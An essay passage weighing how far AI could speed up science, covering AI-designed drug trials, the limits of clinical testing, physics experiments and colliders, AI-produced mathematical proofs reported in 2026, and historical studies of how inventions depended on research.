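The best results so far come from zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger designed using physics-based simulation and machine learning. In a phase 2 trial, 259 patients took one of four doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The goal was to reduce a score for the extent and severity of the disease by at least 75%. About two thirds of patients on the two highest doses achieved this, compared with 6% on the placebo. In December 2025 Takeda, which now owns the drug, announced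 that two phase 3 trials had also succeeded.

The chemistry was difficult because the target, TYK2, closely resembles other proteins that a safe drug should leave alone. But genetic evidence already suggested that blocking TYK2 helps, and another company's TYK2 drug won approval for psoriasis in 2022, so the designers did not have to discover this themselves. The trials are good evidence that computation can help produce a better molecule for a target that researchers already understand.

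Rentosertib is a more demanding test, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico says it went from choosing the target to the first human trial in under 30 months, compared with 5.5 years for the same stages in the table. In 2025 it published a trial of 71 patients in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were somewhat more common on the two higher daily doses than on the placebo.

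The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by 98 millilitres on the highest single dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. The difference is encouraging because patients usually lose around 200 millilitres a year without treatment. But only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo. Combining the published margins of error gives a likely range for the drug's effect, compared with the placebo, from a loss of about 10 millilitres to a gain of about 250, so the drug may have had no effect. A larger and longer trial could show whether it did.

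Other candidates have failed. Recursion, a company in Utah, used machine learning on images of cells to find a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Early scans from a trial of 62 patients looked promising, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group and Wellcome counted the clinical trial results for AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 molecules that had finished phase 1, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with the usual 52%. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, compared with the usual 29%, but ten drugs with the usual success rate would do at least that well about one time in three. These results are consistent with AI already being good at designing safe molecules, but they do not yet show that it can choose better targets.

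### Would better candidates shorten the wait?

Blekhman quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow partly because companies have to test drugs that barely work. Optimists also expect more trials to run at once and to use surrogate measures, such as blood tests, that show an effect before patients recover or die.

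To test the first part of this reply, suppose AI halves the failure rate at every stage from phase 1 to approval but does not change how long each stage takes. The success rates would then be 76%, 64%, 79% and 95%. The table compares the results, using the average times given earlier.

| | Present failure rates | Failure rates halved |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per 100 drugs entering phase 1 | 8 | 37 |
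| Chance that at least one of ten drugs succeeds | 56% | 99% |
| Average wait for a success, testing one drug after another | 61 years | 19 years |
| Time from phase 1 to approval for a drug that succeeds | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |

This might bring a treatment four decades sooner for a disease if companies test one drug at a time. If they test ten in parallel, patients could almost count on a treatment after 10.5 years, unless all ten drugs act on the same wrong target and fail together. But the wait would still be at least 10.5 years, however many good candidates there are, because every successful drug has to go through all the trials.

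Drugs that work much better could reduce that minimum. For a trial that compares two equal groups, statisticians often use the rule

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here n is the number of patients needed in each group, and d is the average benefit divided by the usual spread between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. The smaller trial is much quicker to fill. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine shows how quickly a highly effective product can be tested and authorised. Among about 43,000 volunteers, eight people in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the placebo group. US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

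Proving that a drug is safe takes many people, however well the drug works. If no one in a trial of n people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A company therefore needs to test about 3,000 people to be reasonably sure that a serious reaction affects fewer than one in 1,000. Some harms also take years to appear, as do some benefits, such as slower ageing.

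Surrogate measures can save years if they are reliable. The amount of HIV in the blood predicts illness well, and from the 1990s it let companies test HIV drugs without waiting for patients to develop AIDS. Cholesterol was a less reliable measure for torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug. In a trial of about 15,000 people, the drug raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%, but 93 people taking it died, compared with 59 in the other group. An AI might find a better measure in existing records, but researchers would still need to check that it works for that type of drug by running some trials that follow patients to the final outcome.

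Blekhman thinks that recruiting patients, breeding animals and getting approvals limit research more than reading and forming hypotheses do. He cites Capable, a start-up that says it can go from designing a drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system uses AI to design drugs. The company also relies on its own animal laboratory, experiments approved in advance and vets on standby. Investment can therefore remove some delays that better reasoning cannot, but researchers still have to wait for a drug's effect to appear in a mouse.

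If AI cut discovery from 5.5 years to one, and stronger drugs, good surrogate measures and faster administration halved the 10.5 years of trials and review, a new drug would take a little over six years instead of 16. The number of approvals could grow by a much larger factor, because with the halved failure rates, companies would need to start only about twice as many drugs in phase 1 to get ten times as many approvals. But a larger share of those drugs would reach phase 3, so companies would have to run about seven times as many phase 3 trials and find enough hospitals and willing patients for all of them.

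## What fundamental physics can settle without a new experiment

Drug designers know which physical laws apply in a patient's body but cannot calculate what follows from them, whereas fundamental physicists are still looking for some of the laws. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, including some about the equations of physics. These proofs do not show what dark matter is or how gravity works at the smallest scales. Several theories could answer each of those questions, and physicists lack the measurements to choose between them.

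### More theories than measurements

The Standard Model, which physicists had largely completed by the early 1970s, describes all the known particles and every force except gravity. It is incomplete. For example, it contains no particle that could make up dark matter, the unseen material that outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one. Theorists have proposed many extensions, but Amodei thinks they have too little accelerator data to tell which is right. Dubach's *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* quotes his view that it is "not clear that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent". Amodei's one exception is that a superintelligence might help build a bigger accelerator sooner.

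An episode from 2015 supports him. That December, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain the excess. By August 2016 the collider had produced several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared. Writing more papers faster would not have settled whether the excess was real. The measurement took only eight months because the collider was already running.

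Physicists usually wait much longer. Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle now called the Higgs boson in 1964, and the LHC teams found it 48 years later. The theory did not predict its mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range. Calculation helped narrow this range because the Higgs slightly affects the masses of other particles, but it relied on precise measurements of those masses from earlier accelerators. By early 2012 these implied that the Higgs was probably lighter than about 150 GeV, and it turned out to be 125 GeV. Finding it still took a machine that could produce enough Higgs bosons, since only about one LHC collision in three billion makes one.

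Some of the 48-year wait for the Higgs was due to politics rather than the limits of physics or engineering. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas that might have found the particle about a decade earlier.

CERN's preferred successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, which would run in a new 91-kilometre tunnel. The table compares the two machines. The later dates for the new collider are plans, and CERN's member states have not yet committed the money to build it.

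| Step | Large Hadron Collider | Future Circular Collider, first stage |
|---|---|---|
| First workshop or study | 1984 | 2014 |
| Decision to build | 1994 | about 2028 |
| Start of construction | 1998 | early 2030s |
| First collisions | 2009 | late 2040s |

The first stage would collide electrons with their antiparticles, mainly to study the Higgs closely. A second machine in the same tunnel would collide protons at about six times the LHC's energy, but not until the 2070s. Until then, physicists will mostly rely on an upgraded LHC, which should collect about ten times as much data as the original by the early 2040s. None of these machines is guaranteed to find a new particle.

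### Einstein and Mercury's orbit

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposing case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that minds running a thousand times as fast as ours would still have to wait for some experiments, but argue that these minds could replace many tests with thought and find faster versions of others. Such minds could also run many unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one experiment and separate the results afterwards.

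Their main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. It had strong support before anyone collected new data to test it, because it explained an old problem with Mercury. The planet's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. By 1882 astronomers had found that it turned 43 arcseconds per century more than the pull of the other planets could explain, or about 1/84 of a degree. General relativity predicts an extra turn on each orbit of

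Δφ = 6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²)

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, e measures how stretched the orbit is, and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury goes around the Sun 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century. The formula has no number that Einstein could adjust to improve the fit, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the match was good evidence even though the data were old.

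The If Anyone Builds It page is less accurate about how long it took to test general relativity on new data. It puts the wait at eight years, ending with the solar eclipse of May 1919, when British astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was three and a half years. Eight years is the time since a prediction he published in 1911, which was wrong because he had reasoned from an incomplete theory. He calculated a bend of 0.83 arcseconds, about half the 1.75 that the finished theory gives. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to test the lower figure during an eclipse in August 1914, but war broke out and the Russian authorities detained its leader.

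Einstein found the mistake without any eclipse data, which supports the case for thinking harder. But he also had observations of Mercury, and in 1913 he had calculated that an earlier version of his theory explained only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. A thinker without accurate records of Mercury's position would have missed this discrepancy.

Mercury's orbit also had other possible explanations. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used odd movements of Uranus to predict an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said. He later proposed that another unseen planet, Vulcan, was orbiting close to the Sun and disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but the correct explanation turned out to be a new law of gravity. Physicists face the same choice today over the motions of galaxies, which most attribute to unseen dark matter and a few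 to a different law of gravity.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a fast-thinking civilisation could often avoid choosing between two theories by building devices that work under either. They mention the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose engineers launched a test satellite in 1977 with a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They first left the correction off for about 20 days and found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, while Einstein's theory predicted 446.5. Such designs are one reason to expect engineering to speed up more than fundamental science, because engineers can build a device that works whichever theory is true, but finding out which one is true still takes a measurement.

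### What Einstein took from earlier experiments

Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity (1905), is a better test of how far thought can go, because it had a rival that fitted the same measurements. As Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, recounts, physicists in the 19th century believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's movement through it. They sent light along two paths at right angles, recombined the beams and watched the pattern of bright and dark bands. When they turned the apparatus by 90 degrees, the pattern should have moved by

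N = 2Dv² / (λc²)

Here N is the number of bands, D is the length of each path, v is the speed of the Earth and λ is the wavelength of the light. With paths of 11 metres and a speed of 30 kilometres per second, N is about 0.4. Michelson and Morley saw less than a twentieth of that.

Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), which cancels the expected shift. Einstein dropped the ether and assumed that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. The same shortening follows from these assumptions. Djajadikerta says the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's because it was simpler and led to further results, including E = mc².

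Both sides can use this history. Optimists can say that physicists needed only better judgement, not a new measurement, to prefer Einstein's theory in 1905. A new measurement might have misled them. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann reported that his experiments on fast electrons contradicted both Lorentz's theory and Einstein's. Einstein kept his theory, partly because the theories that fitted Kaufmann's data explained far fewer phenomena, and later experiments supported him.

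But a preference for simple theories can mislead. Djajadikerta's counterexample is J. J. Thomson's model of the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it. The model was simple and fitted what physicists knew in 1904. Within a few years, researchers in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory fired helium nuclei at gold foil and saw a few bounce back, which meant the positive charge had to sit in a tiny nucleus.

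Einstein also relied on many measurements that other people had made. The constant speed of light came from James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which summarised decades of experiments on electricity and magnetism. Historians disagree about how much Einstein thought about Michelson and Morley's result, but without results like theirs he would have had less reason to abandon the ether. General relativity starts from the observation that all objects fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to one part in 20 million by 1889. It is unclear whether today's measurements contain clues as good as these. Most of them agree with the Standard Model, which makes it hard to see where the model fails.

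Existing records may also lack the information a discovery needs. In the 1850s William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames, and he blamed bad air collecting on low ground. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on Farr's data could have predicted the victims of the next outbreak but could not have discovered waterborne microbes, because nobody had recorded them.

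He doubts that present training methods lead to new laws, even when the data are sufficient. Researchers trained one model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits accurately without forming any representation of gravity. A program called AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set from physics textbooks, but it was given clean data with the relevant variables already chosen. General AI models have since produced much more original work than these two specialised systems, though so far mainly in mathematics.

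### Proofs and calculations that need no measurements

Proving a theorem or working out what a known law implies requires no new data. An AI can check its own proofs by writing them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted proved.

An early result in 2026 concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the chance of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude, and they had long assumed that one type of gluon amplitude was always zero. In February OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had found and proved a formula showing that this amplitude is not zero in certain arrangements. The model worked for about 12 hours, according to NE Herald's *GPT-5.2 cracks a theoretical physics puzzle that stumped scientists for years*, and the formula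 passed a standard consistency check. A roundup by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI's competitor, notes that humans identified the problem and the model simplified and generalised their expressions. The result follows from the accepted theory of gluons, so it needed no experiment.

In September OpenAI claimed a much more famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a shrinking, stretching vortex that reaches infinite speed in a finite time while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the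 project began. Translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize. Scientific American reports that the approach built on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

A month later a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which the speed becomes infinite with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reports that their proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

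Neither proof will replace wind tunnel tests. Real fluids cannot move infinitely fast, so the result identifies conditions under which the equations stop describing a fluid. Aircraft designers are still limited by computing power.

OpenAI published its largest release on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings. The manuscripts without a Lean version should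 therefore count as claims for now.

Three weeks later OpenAI announced a proof closer to fundamental physics. Physicists use Yang–Mills theories for every force except gravity, but nobody had shown rigorously that the equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five physicists, who accepted it on 10 November. The committee describes its review in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills, so the physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

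The proof leaves open the other half of the Millennium problem, which is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the result very important but doubts that it will change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well. OpenAI has also announced a proof for a "unified completion of the Standard Model", a phrase that the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) calls too vague to assess. Even a correct proof would show only that such a theory is consistent, and a different one might describe nature.

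The most thoroughly checked result of the year is in pure mathematics. On 20 November Alpöge also released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean code is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct, after several independent programs had checked them. Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still accepts 13 steps without proof.

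Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts that AI will be slow at theoretical work therefore deserve less trust than they did. Witten says ten people like Tadeusz Balaban, who developed the main techniques in the 1980s, could have finished the Yang–Mills proof by the 1990s. A shortage of skilled thinking held up the proof, and AI can supply that thinking.

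HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, thinks choosing a theory of quantum gravity requires new ideas about which physical principles are right. He contrasts this with the Yang–Mills problem, which had a fixed target, a known strategy and an answer that a computer could check. His colleague Kevin Goldstein expects AI systems to become the best theoretical physicists within five years, but thinks a theory of quantum gravity is unlikely soon, mainly because experiments cannot easily reach the relevant energies.

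### What stored data could still show

AI could get more out of measurements that physicists already have. In a collider search, a new particle usually appears as a small excess of events above a background of ordinary ones. If S is the number of extra events and B the number of background events, the strength of the evidence is roughly

Z ≈ S / √B

S and B both grow in proportion to the amount of data, so Z grows with the square root of that amount. An analysis that removes three quarters of the background and keeps all the signal doubles Z, which is as good as collecting four times as much data. APS's *The Rise of the Data Physicist* (2023) describes how machine learning already helps with searches like this, including those for dark matter particles. Physics World reports that neural networks have let particle physicists extract more information from less data.

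This cannot help if the particle is too heavy for the LHC to make, because S is then zero. It also cannot recover data that nobody kept. Particles cross inside the LHC's detectors up to 40 million times a second, and the largest detectors save at most a few thousand of these crossings each second. Programs select which ones to save, and they might discard an unfamiliar particle every time. A better AI could improve the selection, but only for future collisions.

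Searching more widely also produces more false alarms. If an AI looks for 10,000 unrelated patterns and none of them are real, about 13 will still reach Z = 3 (three standard deviations) by chance. Physicists normally require Z = 5, which chance produces about once in 3.5 million tries, and they want to see the effect again in new data. The excess of photon pairs that appeared at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015 disappeared when physicists collected more data in 2016.

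Stored data could contain an overlooked signal of dark matter, or could rule out more of the candidates. Many remain, and the masses that theorists consider range over about 90 powers of ten.

Stored data have already tested one idea about quantum gravity. Some theories suggest that very energetic light travels slightly slower than other light. The effect would be tiny, but it would add up over a long journey:

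delay ≈ (E / E_P) × travel time

Here E is the energy of the photon and E_P is the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, at which physicists expect quantum effects in gravity to be strong. In 2009 NASA's Fermi satellite recorded a 31 GeV photon from an explosion more than seven billion light years away. The formula gives a delay of about 0.6 seconds, or about one second if we include the expansion of the universe. The photon arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the burst, which narrowly ruled out an effect of that size. In 2013 other researchers applied better statistical methods to Fermi's data and made the limit about six times as strict.

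Many other theories of quantum gravity predict no such delay. Dubach notes that string theory, the best-known candidate, has roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible solutions, each describing a different universe. If existing measurements excluded all but one in 10²⁰⁰ of them, 10³⁰⁰ would remain. An AI might find a principle that selects one, and could then check it against the known particle masses without a new experiment, as Einstein checked general relativity against Mercury's known orbit. But nobody knows whether such a principle exists.

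### New instruments and faster construction

Engineering can speed up fundamental science by supplying new data. Michelson's interferometer was a new instrument in the 1880s, and LIGO is a much larger version of it. If someone builds the detectors that Krenn's program designed, astronomers could observe many more black-hole collisions and test general relativity more strictly.

The largest dark matter detectors hold several tonnes of liquid xenon deep underground, where physicists watch for a particle hitting a nucleus. To interpret a hit, or the lack of one, they need to know how the nucleus would respond. The laws are known, but the calculation is too difficult for a nucleus as large as xenon. MIT Physics describes work by Phiala Shanahan and colleagues on machine-learning methods that need no training data and may make such calculations possible. The results would make each measurement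 more informative.

Other detectors look for axions, hypothetical particles that might turn into microwaves inside a strong magnet. The axion's mass is unknown, so researchers have to tune the detector slowly through the possible frequencies. In 2021 a team at Yale reported that squeezed microwaves, which work like the squeezed light in LIGO, had doubled the speed of its search. If an AI found ten improvements that each doubled the speed and all worked together, a search of several centuries could take a few months. But if dark matter affects ordinary matter only through gravity, neither type of detector will find it.

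For quantum gravity, the most promising cheap experiment is one that two groups of theorists proposed in 2017. Experimenters would put each of two tiny diamonds into a quantum state in which it is in two places at once. If gravity follows quantum rules, the pull between the diamonds should entangle them. The size of the effect is about

φ = Gm²t / (ħd)

Here m is the mass of each diamond, d is the distance between them, t is how long the state lasts and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. φ has to be close to 1 for the effect to be visible. Diamonds of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms held 0.2 millimetres apart for 2.5 seconds give about 0.8. The heaviest particles anyone has sent along two paths at once, clusters of about 7,000 sodium atoms, are tens of millions of times lighter. Doing the same with a diamond that heavy is an engineering problem under known laws, so AI could plausibly help a lot. A positive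 result would be strong evidence that gravity is not purely classical, though it would not show which quantum theory of gravity is correct.

Faster construction would matter most for colliders. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and did most of its mapping in the last two years with improved equipment. A collider is harder to speed up this way because it produces nothing until the whole ring works, whereas biologists could use each stretch of the genome as soon as they had read it. In 2008, nine days after the LHC started, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets stopped it for 14 months.

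If everything after a decision in 2028 took half the planned time, the Future Circular Collider could start around 2038 instead of 2048. Better materials or manufacturing could bring forward the proton machine planned for the 2070s by decades, because its schedule depends partly on magnets much stronger than the LHC's. Engineers are considering copper-oxide superconductors for these magnets. The proton machine might produce dark matter particles, but astronomical observations or underground detectors would still be needed to confirm that the same particles fill the galaxy.

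Physicists could not build a collider that reaches the Planck energy. With magnets of the same strength, the energy of a proton ring grows in proportion to its size. The LHC collides protons at 13,600 GeV, so a ring that reached the Planck energy would have to be about 2,500 light years around.

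## How much past technology waited for new science

If historians could establish how much past technology had to wait for new science, we could roughly estimate how much an AI could invent from present knowledge. In the 1960s, two American studies traced technologies back to their sources and reached very different results. Project Hindsight attributed only 0.3% of the advances in a set of modern weapons to undirected research, which aims to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem. TRACES attributed about 70% of the key events behind five innovations to undirected research.

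### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The US Defense Department ran Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from about $10 billion of research spending since 1945. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a radar and a transport aircraft. In each system, they looked for anything its predecessor had lacked, then traced it to its origins through documents and interviews. They called each step in that history an event, meaning the conception of a new idea and the first demonstration that it could work.

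The teams documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a fuller search would have found. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969) classified 91% of these events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the scientists had a practical problem in mind.

The IIT Research Institute carried out the other study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. Both studies therefore reached results that suited their sponsors.

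| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 weapons and other military systems | Magnetic ferrites, video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, electron microscope, matrix isolation |
| Period searched | Mostly after 1945; some science from 1935 | Back to the 1850s |
| What counted | New ideas, up to the first demonstration, that the previous system had not used | Key research and development events that led to the innovation |
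| Share from undirected research | 0.3% | About 70% |

Ferrites are magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory. In matrix isolation, chemists trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them.

### How the starting date changed the answer

TRACES found that undirected research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before an innovation. For a missile designed in 1958, that peak would fall between 1928 and 1938, almost entirely before the period Hindsight covered.

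Hindsight's count left out older science that later inventions depended on, such as the theory behind the transistor. Hindsight's teams found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to do something: the thermal battery, and transistors and similar devices. The final report says that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids would hardly have invented the transistor. But physicists had worked out the basis of that theory by the early 1930s, so Hindsight counted no events from it.

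Hindsight's own data also support a larger figure than 0.3%. Just under 16% of the technology events depended on science done since 1935. Together with the science events, these make up about 24% of all events. The other technology events came from 19th-century theory or trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation.

Hindsight's teams had instructions to stop once they reached the technology of the previous system, so its charts would show few events in the earliest years even if there had been many. The charts do show few early events, but that is weak evidence that a longer period would not have changed the result very much.

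The samples also differed, in that most of Hindsight's systems improved on similar earlier ones, while TRACES chose new kinds of technology, which probably depend more on science. In Hindsight, the new howitzer needed only five to seven events, such as better steel and a way to weld aluminium, while the step from the first Minuteman missile to the second needed about 50. Both studies examined only successes and gave every event equal weight, so a new theory of solids would count the same as a new welding method.

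*Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a Physics Today report from the time, describes scientists' criticism of the project. Federal officials also doubted that Hindsight had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general. Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed Hindsight, similarly warned in his final report that nobody could use the findings to judge the value of the whole stock of knowledge.

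Both headline figures have a further limitation as evidence about what AI could invent. They classify research by the researcher's motive, but a designer who lacks a measurement has to wait for it regardless of why someone makes it. Tracing an invention back to earlier research also does not prove that the inventor needed all of it. Histories of the electron microscope usually begin with Louis de Broglie's 1924 proposal that electrons behave as waves, but Ernst Ruska, who built the first such microscope with Max Knoll in 1931, later said that they had not heard of de Broglie's idea when they started.

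In a survey published in 1991, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked executives at 76 large American companies what share of their new products would have been substantially delayed, or never developed, without academic research from the previous 15 years. The share was 11% overall, 27% in the drug industry and 1% in the oil industry. These figures are executives' estimates, and they leave out research done by companies. But the large differences between industries suggest that no single share would apply to technology as a whole.

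### From patents back to papers

Patents allow much larger samples. A patent must list earlier work that bears on whether the invention is new, which can include scientific papers. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used these citations in 2017 to connect 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles. They gave a patent a distance of one from science if it cites a paper directly, two if it instead cites a patent that does, and so on.

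They found that 61% of patents connect to an earlier paper by some chain of citations, and 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent. Most of the connected patents and papers are two to four citations away from the other group. Jones told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that he would not have expected such a high share of papers to connect to patents.

The result is good evidence that science and invention are widely connected, but weak evidence that a particular invention needed a particular paper. Suppose each patent cites ten earlier patents. Three steps of citations can then reach 1,000 patents, and if only one of those cites a paper, the first patent is four steps from science. In addition, patent lawyers and examiners choose citations to settle what is legally new, not to record what the inventor learned from.

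An inventor may have used science even if no chain of citations leads back to it. For example, an engineer who calculates the flow through a pump has no reason to cite Navier or Stokes. Project Hindsight's teams found that engineers mostly used science once it was in textbooks and tables, and that many of the books they relied on were at least 15 years old.

Later studies have examined whether being closer to science makes a patent more valuable. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) finds that patents that build directly on science are worth more when they cite better science, as measured by how often the cited papers are themselves cited. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer find that patents closer to science are more novel, and more likely to be worth either a great deal or very little. Some of this may be because companies with good scientists are better at inventing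 anyway.

*Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (2021) reports that breakthroughs tend to draw on a mixture of new papers and papers from widely different dates. If breakthroughs really need the new papers, an AI limited to present knowledge might produce many useful inventions but a smaller share of the most important ones. The mixture also suggests that older science can remain useful for a long time before someone combines it with the right new result.

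### Recombining what already exists

The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, drawn from a set of about 161,000. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses these codes to measure how often inventors combine existing technologies.

Of patents granted between 1790 and 2010, 77% have at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had a single code, but the share has since fallen to about 12%. About 60% of patents introduce a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and that rate has stayed almost constant for two centuries. The rest reuse an existing combination, usually to improve on it. New codes, by contrast, became much rarer after about 1870. By this count, inventors had already used around 150,000 of the codes by the late 19th century.

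This is weak evidence that the basic parts of modern technology are more than a century old, because when the Patent Office creates a code, it also adds the code to every earlier patent that fits. A code created in 1990 can therefore date from 1880 if somebody did something similar then with a much cruder device.

A combination of codes can also include new science. The 1980 patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, has 24 codes, 20 of them from the same broad class, so by Youn and colleagues' measure it is mostly a combination of closely related technologies. But the technique used enzymes that biologists had isolated only a few years before the inventors applied for the patent, and nobody in 1970 could have calculated those enzymes from known physics.

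One code covers measuring with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. It counts as only one of 161,000 codes, although no such superconductor was known until Bednorz and Müller's experiments in 1986. So the small number of new codes is weak evidence of how much new data inventors needed.

The codes do show that inventors will not run out of combinations. There are about 13 billion possible pairs, and inventors had used roughly five million combinations of any size by 2010. Most pairs would be useless, and Youn and colleagues give the example of a toothbrush that makes espresso. If one pair in a million were useful, there would be about 13,000 useful pairs, but there would be only 13 if it were one in a billion. The patent records don't show which of these guesses is closer.

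### Why the bicycle came so late

Another way to look for undiscovered designs is to find inventions that people could have made much earlier. The bicycle is a popular example. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, asked in a 2019 essay why it took so long. A bicycle needs no physics beyond the laws of motion, which Isaac Newton published in 1687. But Karl Drais, a German forestry official, did not ride the first known two-wheeler with steering until 1817.

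Drais's machine had no pedals, so he pushed it along with his feet. It was mostly wood, and a good wheelwright could probably have built one centuries earlier. Builders seem to have lacked the idea that a rider can balance on two wheels in line by steering. Some historians add that a poor harvest in 1816 had made horses expensive to feed, so people may also have lacked a reason to try before then. Nobody used Newton's laws to design the machine, and a full mathematical account of how a bicycle stays upright came only in 1899.

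It took almost another 50 years for pedals to become popular. French makers attached them directly to the front wheel in the 1860s, which limited the speed:

v = π · D · g · n

Here v is the speed, D is the diameter of the driven wheel, n is how many times the pedals turn per minute, and g is how many times the wheel turns for each turn of the pedals. With the pedals fixed to the wheel, g is 1. At 60 turns a minute, a wheel 0.9 metres across gives about 10 kilometres per hour. Makers therefore built front wheels up to about 1.5 metres across, which gave 17 kilometres per hour but made falls dangerous. A chain that turns a 0.7-metre wheel twice for each turn of the pedals gives almost the same speed and keeps the rider at a safe height.

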